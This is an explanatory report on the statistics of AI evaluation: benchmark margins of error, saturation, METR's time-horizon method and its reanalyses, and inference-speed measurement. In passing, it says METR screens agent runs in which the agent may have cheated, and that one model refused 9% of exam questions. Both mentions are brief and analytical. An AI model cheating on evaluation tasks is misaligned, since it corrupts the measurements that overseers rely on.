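Paired comparisons would give narrower confidence intervals. Even so, the tests with the most realistic tasks tend to be the least precise, because tasks that take an agent hours are expensive to write and run, which limits the sample size.

Miller also estimates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. This figure contains an arithmetic slip. The stated assumptions, which include no random variation in answers, give about 730. If answers vary as in the case above and each model gets one attempt, the requirement rises to about 3,600. Few tests of long tasks have nearly that many questions.

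### False winners

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one comparison, but a leaderboard allows many. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, a tester who checked every pair would expect to find about two "significant" differences.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, a difference has to exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. The paired margin between A and B would grow from 3.9 to about 6.5 points, and B's 4-point lead would no longer be significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead analyses all the models together and allows for clusters. It warns that its single estimate of how similar the items in a cluster are may fit badly when the questions on some passages are much more repetitive than those on others.

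Choosing the highest-scoring of many settings creates false improvements in the same way. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts, each with a true score of 80%, and tests each on a different random sample of 200 items. The best of the ten will score about 84% on average, four points above its true score. Testing every prompt on the same items reduces this error but doesn't remove it. As with scaffolds, the developer can avoid the error by choosing the prompt on separate practice items.

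### What the margin leaves out

These margins account for random variation in which items were chosen and in the model's answers, but not for how well the items represent the construct. Miller's method assumes that items are drawn at random from a large pool, but designers often use whatever they can find. If SWE-bench Verified added 5,000 more Django bug reports, its margin would become very small, but we would learn no more about other kinds of programming.

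The margin of error also leaves out the effects of faulty answer keys, contamination and a poor scaffold, because each pushes the score in the same direction on every run. The ± 1 in "84% ± 1" is therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

Testers may underestimate even the statistical error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true margins are 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

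### Near the ceiling

As scores approach 100%, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks and margins of error narrow, but the largest possible lead shrinks faster. On a 200-item test, a model that scores 97.5% fails five items. A successor with a perfect score would lead by five items, one too few for statistical significance, so a single run could not show that any later model was better.

Item response theory leads to the same result. Under its one-parameter formula, the information an item provides about a model's ability is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of passing the item. This is 0.25 for an item the model passes half the time and 0.0475 for one it passes 95% of the time, so about five of the easier items provide as much information as one of the harder ones. For items with a 99% pass rate, the number needed rises to about 25.

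Errors in the answer key make the last few points of a score misleading. If six of the 200 answers in the key are wrong, a model that scores 99% must have matched at least four of the wrong answers, perhaps from memory.

One way to separate models with close scores is to set a stricter standard for passing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, arranged in families of four. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

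Much of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. The wider range of scores also comes with wider margins of error, so it doesn't by itself make the models easier to tell apart.

### Sixty benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant, because a better model might still score higher. Saturation can be good news, since models that all score nearly perfectly on a valid test have learned the task.

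The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly ones that developers report often or researchers cite often. For each, Akhtar and colleagues took the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divided it by the standard error of that gap to get *R*, and calculated

$$S=e^{-R^2}$$

The index *S* is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an *S* of 0.7 or more, which the study counts as saturated, and 14 of those had an *S* of 0.9 or more.

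The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on an unusual choice. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. This treats a test with 10,000 items as if it had 100, which makes its margins of error ten times wider. Suppose the best model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth best scores 93.5%. The index is 0.81, which counts as saturated, although the usual formula puts the models 4.6 standard errors apart. When the researchers used the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band of the study's five, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the count of saturated benchmarks.

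The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one where they are all stuck at 40%.

Benchmarks over five years old were saturated more often than those released in the past two years (54.5% against 42.9%), but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression on all the factors together, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. Some of the effect of the number of items comes from how the index is calculated, because more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. Popularity made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for age.

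Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have stayed useful for years. Akhtar and colleagues treat this finding as tentative because crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. It is still plausible, since experts can write questions that are harder for models, and a harder test takes longer to saturate.

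#### Does hiding the test help?

Surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks, whose test items are hidden, were about as saturated as public ones. They suggest that developers can still adapt to a test's general style once the test becomes widely known, and conclude that designers should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether secrecy helps prevent saturation. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that result would occur by chance about 6% of the time, given how common saturation was overall.

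The usual case for private tests is that they stop models from scoring points with memorised answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private tests in September, it said the purpose was "to prevent gaming". By October, it was basing 60% of its index on private tests or hidden answers. But models can still improve, and as they do, their scores on a private test will approach the maximum. A designer who wants a test to last therefore needs harder items or regular new ones, and also has good reason to keep the test private if its scores are to be believed.

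It is hard to keep a test private because the tester has to send the items to the developer's computers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private items.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Much effort went into making Humanity's Last Exam hard enough that models would not quickly reach top scores. Scale AI says that contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. When the exam launched in January 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) nevertheless thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the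 end of that year.

Within weeks, OpenAI's deep research agent reached 26.6% (Fortune, 2025). Some of that jump came from the set-up, because an agent that gathers information for up to half an hour has an advantage over a model answering from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record in February 2026 with 48.4%, slightly behind the forecast. In a June 2026 comparison by R&D World (2026), the highest scores were 59.0% without tools, from Claude Mythos 5, and 64.7% with tools, from the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

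With tools, Mythos 5 scored 64.5%. The exam had about 3,000 questions at launch, which gives each score a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the 0.2-point gap between the two Claude models is too small to show a real difference. GPT-5.5 scored 52.2%, and its 12-point gap behind them is far too large to be chance. Top scores had covered more than half of the exam's range in under 18 months, but the exam could still separate some leading models.

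When two scores are close, scoring decisions can matter more than chance. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 53% for Fable 5, which refused 9% of the questions. If those refusals counted as failures, the model correctly answered about 58% of the questions it didn't refuse. That difference of about 5 points is about three times the margin of error.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. For a model that scores about 65%, the shorter test raises the margin of error from 1.7 to 3 points. The larger margin is reasonable if the refinement removed many of the errors in the exam's answer key, because adding questions doesn't average those out.

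## What does a time horizon show?

A score of 70% means little outside its own benchmark, and a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once their scores approach 100%. METR's time horizon is meant to avoid both problems. It expresses an AI agent's ability as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) uses task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any one of them.

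METR's chart of horizons against release dates is one of the most quoted in AI. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart also helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders.

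### From tasks to hours

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite, which came out in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Short tasks, such as looking up a fact online, take people a few minutes. Long tasks typically involve debugging a complicated system in which every repair uncovers another fault, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a failure.

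METR usually collects about four timed attempts per task from the professionals it hires. It leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the other times. If two programmers succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task's length is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

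Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set, then does about six separate runs of each task in the main set, with limits on time and tokens. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs before METR counts the results.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's passes and failures:

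$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of passing a task that takes people a time *t*, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the one-parameter version of item response theory, with human time standing in for difficulty and a separate slope for each agent. It is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

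$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1, so the agent has a 50% chance of success. A program searches for the values of *h* and β that make the recorded results most probable.

Some of the tasks are closely related, so METR groups the tasks into 79 families and weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. This keeps a large family from dominating the fit. Sixteen related tasks, for example, get a weight of a quarter each and together count as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate the margin of error, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve each time.

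### The 80% horizon

An even chance of success is too low for many uses, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. At 80%, the odds of passing are 0.8/0.2, or 4. Setting (*h*/*t*)^β equal to 4 and solving for *t* gives

$$t_{80}=h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

If two agents both have a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour for the agent with a β of 1 and about 24 minutes for the agent with a β of 0.6. The table compares the two agents at other task lengths.

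| Time the task takes people | Chance of success if β = 1 | Chance of success if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |

These agents would have the same 50% time horizon. But the first is better for short jobs done without supervision, and the second is better for long, difficult jobs where failure does little harm and success is very valuable.

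METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The same formula would put it at about two and a half minutes for the first agent and seven seconds for the second. To measure it properly, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short. A handful of broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### Common misreadings

A time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works or how fast it is, because the agent's working time isn't in the formula. Agents are usually much quicker than people on METR's tasks, partly because they can often write code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error. If a company moved a model to faster chips, users would get answers sooner, but the horizon would stay the same.

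The time horizon also does not measure how much work an agent can get through. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do one each. In a long task, later steps must depend on what happened in earlier ones.

The "50%" is also easy to misread. It is an average across tasks, and an agent may pass some tasks of that length in every run and fail others in every run, rather than passing each one half the time. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of them in every run, failed another third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same result, while a formula much like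 METR's predicted about 60% if runs were independent.

This affects how much a retry helps after a failure. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the success rate to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern, the rate would rise to only about 58%, assuming a 50% chance per run on the third of tasks with mixed results.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can take over a working day, or any fixed share of a job. METR's hours measure how long software work takes a newcomer to the project. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across paid work, so a model with a horizon of hours in programming might have one of minutes elsewhere. Most human projects that last months also involve colleagues, whereas the tasks in METR's earlier suites are self-contained and involve no interaction with people. It is therefore unclear what a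 one-year horizon would mean for such a project.

### From minutes to the edge of the suite

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also revised the descriptions, scoring or human times of 53 tasks. It switched to different testing software as well, which had a smaller effect than the task changes.

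GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The last column below converts METR's doubling times into yearly growth.

| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
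| 1.0 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 1.0 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR's new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old one. The added tasks narrowed the margins of error for strong models, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In the old suite, it had timed people on six of the 14.

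Models soon passed many of the long tasks in the new suite as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that Cotra, who has since joined METR, made in January 2026. The forecast was a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model passed so many of the long tasks that the data barely showed at what task length its success rate would drop to half.

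In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The fitted curve still gives estimates above 16 hours, but they are mostly extrapolated from shorter tasks, because no tasks are longer than 30 hours and few are close to that length. The method therefore has an upper limit, and raising it requires finding longer tasks.

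### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, evaluates publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite has more open-ended work and tasks that METR expects would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes its figures from The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time for leading models at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A working week is about 40 hours, so the models have reached the upper end of Cotra's January forecast a month early.

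Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, probably because measuring them is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, so timing people on 30 such tasks would take 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work. Some attempts would also fail and produce no usable time.

Experts' estimates of how long tasks take can be very inaccurate. METR compared such estimates with the times people later recorded on the same tasks, and concluded that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore take 10 hours or 160. Random errors partly cancel over many tasks. But if experts tend to overestimate long tasks, the error doesn't cancel, and "a working week" could really be two or three days.

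#### Tasks that need judgement

Some of the new tasks have no answer that a program can check. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers might use. The researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

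The evaluation designs have improved, though. METR rated those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and it rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR would need to adopt a design. It would help to know how many designs by outside researchers METR would use. If it would use only one in ten, the models' failure would be weaker evidence against their ability than if it would use most of them.

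There are too few judgement tasks to support a doubling time. Faisal reports that Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The 3.6-month doubling therefore applies only to work that can be checked. For judgement tasks, the update gives two grades a year apart, which show improvement but not how fast it is happening.

OpenAI reported a similar gap that same week, with its models doing worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons calculated from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates based on METR's chart. The horizons from internal data were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The chart-based estimates were 33 times as long for OpenAI and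 41 times as long for Google.

Those chart-based estimates are converted from Epoch AI's capability index rather than measured by METR, so they also carry the conversion's error. The two sets of estimates may also count different people's hours. If the companies count the time of employees who know the project, their 16-minute tasks could take a newcomer an hour or more. That might explain part of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it. An agent's horizon inside a company is likely to be much shorter than the one on METR's chart.

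### How far the hours can move

A time horizon depends on many choices, and researchers have tested most of them by changing them and recalculating. METR did this in March 2026, when Opus 4.6 led its chart. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focused on the human completion times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a different set of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
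| Fit another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Leave out the public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others | METR |
| Count every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | METR |
| Correct for random errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, possibly 0–60% | METR |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
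| Assume that all human times err in one direction | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

Failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon because of the curve METR fits. Strong models occasionally fail a task that takes people a few minutes. Under METR's formula, such a failure is almost impossible for a model with a long horizon and a steep slope, so including it makes the fitted slope shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

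METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the longest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the longest 80% horizon was about twice the shortest. METR then tested the methods by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The same formula with one slope shared by all models predicted best. If that version is right, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon, 4^(−1/β), for every model, so the chart of 80% horizons adds no information about which model is more dependable.

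One of the changes corrected a mistake. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program penalized steep slopes, which inflated strong models' 50% horizons. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

Random errors in the human times inflate long horizons for a different reason. METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include an unusual number whose times came out too high. If some "20-hour" tasks are really 10-hour tasks, a model that passes them gets too much credit. METR corrected for this by adding extra noise to the times, observing how the horizons changed, and projecting the pattern back to zero noise. The range in the table is wide because this is a long extrapolation.

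Leaving out failed attempts probably makes METR's times too short. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take more than ten hours, but the average includes only the people who finished. The other error probably makes the times too long, and nobody knows which is larger. Most of METR's alternative estimates stay inside the published intervals, but an interval from 5 to 66 hours is wide enough to include very different estimates.

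### Twenty-eight minutes that hardly matter

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that could change slope to fit the data but never slope downwards. In a second version, they also let each task's difficulty differ from what its length would suggest.

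The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take a few minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty is 10 for a three-minute task, 11 for a 30-minute task and 16 for a five-hour task. A model whose ability rises from 10 to 11 increases its time horizon tenfold. The next tenfold increase requires five times as much improvement, but the two increases look the same height on METR's chart.

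On all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, both new versions predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight line did. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of those the new horizon fell outside METR's published interval. These include models of GPT-4's generation. The leading models of 2026 have horizons of hours, well beyond the flat stretch.

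Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own improved horizons were. METR's straight-line formula seems to have tracked ability well but converted some of it into the wrong number of minutes. For the older models, the shape of the line is therefore more trustworthy than the times in minutes.

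They don't dispute that the trend is exponential, but they see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. Difficulty could flatten again, for instance if a 100-hour task is mostly a 20-hour task with more typing, and models would then get through that range with little improvement. Difficulty could also rise steeply. Neither change would be visible in the straight-line fit, so METR's longer tasks need this check before anyone draws strong conclusions from a jump from one week to two.

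In some other fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time and AI success are only weakly correlated on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economic tasks. A time horizon in such a field would be close to meaningless, because the model's chance of success hardly depends on how long the task takes humans.

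### Why the doubling time holds up better

ErnestScribbler found that although horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the doubling time stays the same. Suppose two models released a year apart have horizons of one hour and eight hours. That is three doublings in twelve months, or one every four months. If every human time in the suite is twice as long as it should be, the true horizons are 30 minutes and four hours, which is still three doublings.

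An error that affects only the long tasks does change the slope. If the one-hour times are right but the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, the horizon doubled only twice, once every six months. If those tasks really take 16 hours, it doubled four times, once every three months. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, and the available data can't rule this out. Those programmers' times would be too short, so true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Estimated times could also cause such an error, since METR uses them mainly for long tasks. The November suite depends on them more than any earlier version, which makes its 3.6-month doubling time less certain than the older figures.

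The tasks themselves make a bigger difference than the treatment of human times. Version 1.1 cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a change of about 20%, though many of the tasks were the same. Starting the line in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens it further, to 89 days. Each of these figures describes very fast growth, and an error large enough to turn it into slow growth would have to be far bigger than any of the reanalyses found. But a forecaster who extends the line for two years at 131 days gets a horizon 48 times as long as today's, and at 89 days about 300 times. The data can't settle which is right. (Whether a doubling in hours amounts to a fixed step in progress is a separate matter.)

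### Few tasks, in a field that developers train for

Even if all the statistics are sound, a critic could object that the result comes from a few long tasks in an area where developers concentrate their training. Opus 4.6's results support the first part of this objection. Without the public tasks, its horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR traced nearly all of the difference to five machine-learning tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 passed three of these tasks on every run, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had passed one of the three on none of its runs, another on a quarter and the third on half.

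Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model when its answer passes a check. It works best where a program can do the checking, as it can for nearly all the tasks behind METR's trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where answers are easy to verify. It warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

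METR agrees that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, but says its intervals already account for it. This is a fair answer to concerns about the number of tasks, since the intervals are wide because METR resamples the tasks when calculating them, and the trend has continued through two expansions of the suite.

METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on any of the public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. Opus 4.6 is also generally good at tasks like those in RE-Bench, where the aim is to make a program or a model perform as well as possible. About 85% of the suite is private, and most models score about the same when the public tasks are excluded. Private tasks are good protection against memorised answers, but we can't tell from them whether a model was trained on thousands of similar tasks, which would raise its horizon even if no private tasks had leaked.

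Such practice may still produce real skill. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), and to one that converted a very large game to run on another system. These jobs would take a person weeks or months. The agents' results were imperfect but better than expected from their time horizons. Like METR's tasks, though, the jobs were unusually well specified, so they are evidence that the skill extends to much longer software projects, but they don't show whether it extends to vaguer ones.

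METR's last reply is that it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. This is its best answer to the objection that the trend is specific to software, although its result on video shows that the method doesn't work everywhere. The evidence still supports the claim that the length of well-specified, checkable software tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling in well under a year, which is narrower than the claim people usually take from the chart.

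Two changes would make the next version more informative. METR admits that it updated its pool of tasks without strict selection criteria. A selection rule set in advance would stop the mix of tasks from drifting between versions. METR could also pick ten of the new week-long tasks at random and pay people to do them. Even one successful attempt at each, about 400 hours of work in total, would begin to show whether the estimates for long tasks are too high or too low.

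## How is the running speed of an AI system measured?

Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people. An AI system's measured running time depends on when the tester starts and stops the clock, how many other users the system is serving, and whether a wrong answer counts as finishing the task.

### What testers time

Most services send each token to the user as soon as the model produces it, so testers need several readings from a single request.

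- Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token. It includes the trip across the network, any time in a queue and the time the model takes to process the prompt.
- Output speed, in tokens per second, is how fast the rest of the answer arrives.
- End-to-end latency is the whole wait, from sending the request to receiving the last token.
- Throughput is the total tokens per second across all users.

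For an answer of *n* tokens at an output speed of *s*, end-to-end latency is roughly

$$T = T_{\text{first}} + \frac{n}{s}$$

An average doesn't show how long the slowest requests take, so testers also report tail percentiles. The 95th percentile, or P95, is the wait that 95% of requests don't exceed. If 94 out of 100 requests take one second to start and the other six take 20 seconds, the median and P90 are both one second, but P95 is 20 seconds. Slow requests matter a great deal to agents, which may call a model dozens of times in one task. If slow requests occur at random at this rate, an agent that makes 50 calls has about a 5% chance of avoiding them all.

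### Why more users slow each one

Memory speed often limits output speed. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights (its parameters) from memory, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain in a post for the cloud company DigitalOcean. The memory of AMD's MI355X chip delivers 8 terabytes a second. At that rate, reading 80 gigabytes of weights takes 10 milliseconds, so a single user could get at most 100 tokens a second.

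Once the chip has read the weights, it can use them to compute a token for each of many users. This is called batching. Each user still adds some work, because the chip has to read the stored record of that user's conversation and do the arithmetic. If reading the weights takes *W* seconds and each user adds *c* seconds, then with *B* users

$$\text{speed per user}=\frac{1}{W+cB}\qquad\qquad \text{throughput}=\frac{B}{W+cB}$$

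The table uses a *W* of 10 milliseconds and an invented *c* of 0.1 milliseconds.

| Users at once | Speed per user (tokens per second) | Throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 |

The first 100 users increase the operator's output 50 times while halving each user's speed. The next 300 raise output by only 60% and cut each user's remaining speed by more than half. Higher throughput lowers the cost of each token, so operators have to trade cost against speed. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculated the best available combinations of cost and speed for popular models. Erdil's fuller version of the formula also includes the limits of the network between chips and different ways of splitting a model across them.

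Throughput alone can give a false impression of the speed users experience. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave reported a system that produced 441,740 tokens a second from the model DeepSeek-R1 while handling 16,384 requests at once. That is about 27 tokens a second for each request, and for one request in 20, the first token took more than 5.77 seconds to arrive.

### Time per correct answer

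A system that writes more tokens per second can still take longer to finish an answer if the answer takes more tokens. Suppose system A starts writing after 0.5 seconds, writes 100 tokens a second and uses 1,000 tokens for an answer. System B starts after 1 second and writes 200 tokens a second, but uses 6,000 tokens because it reasons at length first. System A finishes in 10.5 seconds and system B in 31 seconds.

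$$T_A = 0.5+\frac{1000}{100}=10.5\text{ seconds}\qquad\qquad T_B = 1+\frac{6000}{200}=31\text{ seconds}$$

B has twice the output speed but takes three times as long. Its time to first token is also misleading, because if 5,500 of B's tokens are reasoning, the answer begins only after 28.5 seconds.

Now suppose A is right half the time and B 90% of the time, and the user repeats a question until the answer is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the user needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

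$$\text{expected time per correct answer}=\frac{T}{p}$$

This gives 21 seconds for A and about 34 for B. A is still faster if the user notices every error immediately and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

Checking usually takes time, though. If it adds *k* seconds to every attempt, the expected time is (*T* + *k*)/*p*, and the two systems tie when *k* is about 15 seconds. A user who needs a minute to check each answer would spend 141 seconds per correct answer with A and 101 with B.

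Retries often aren't independent either. On METR's tasks, an agent that fails once usually fails again. If A gets the same half of the questions wrong every time, retrying won't help with those, and the user needs B.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines time per task as the number of tokens a model uses on each task divided by its output speed. This measure would show that B takes longer than A, but it doesn't account for B's higher accuracy.

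### MLPerf

MLPerf, a set of tests managed by the industry consortium MLCommons, times AI systems under common rules. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for review.

#### Training to a set quality

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. A company could raise a simpler measure, the number of examples processed per second, without finishing training sooner. If larger batches double that rate but the model then needs three times as many examples to reach the same quality, training takes 1.5 times as long. Training time also varies by chance, so MLPerf requires several runs, drops the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest.

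In the June 2026 round, CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, to the target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 chips, or about 276 chip-hours, according to 凤凰网's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the original model. Newer chips can't explain a ten-thousandfold difference, which arises because the test covers only a small part of a full training run. The result is good evidence of how quickly a system does that kind of work, but a company planning a run of several months also has to allow for broken chips and interruptions, which rarely occur in two minutes.

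The latest MLPerf round came out on 16 November. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) says that NVIDIA came first in every test and was the only chipmaker with results in all of them. Google (2026) published ten results, on its own chips and on NVIDIA's. Because companies choose which tests to enter, a first place means less in tests that few rivals entered.

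#### Answering under different loads

MLPerf Inference times trained models. In its offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start and can group them in any way. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times and nearly all must meet a latency limit. An interactive scenario sets tighter limits.

Measured speed depends heavily on the test scenario. StorageReview reports that a system of 288 NVIDIA chips running DeepSeek-R1 produced 2.49 million tokens a second offline and 1.56 million in the server scenario, where the need to respond promptly reduced throughput by 38%.

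Systems also have to meet an accuracy floor, which is usually 99% of the original model's score and for some tests 99.9%. If the original scores 80%, a system with a 99% floor must score at least 79.2%. Without this rule, a company could get faster results by simplifying the model until its output was useless.

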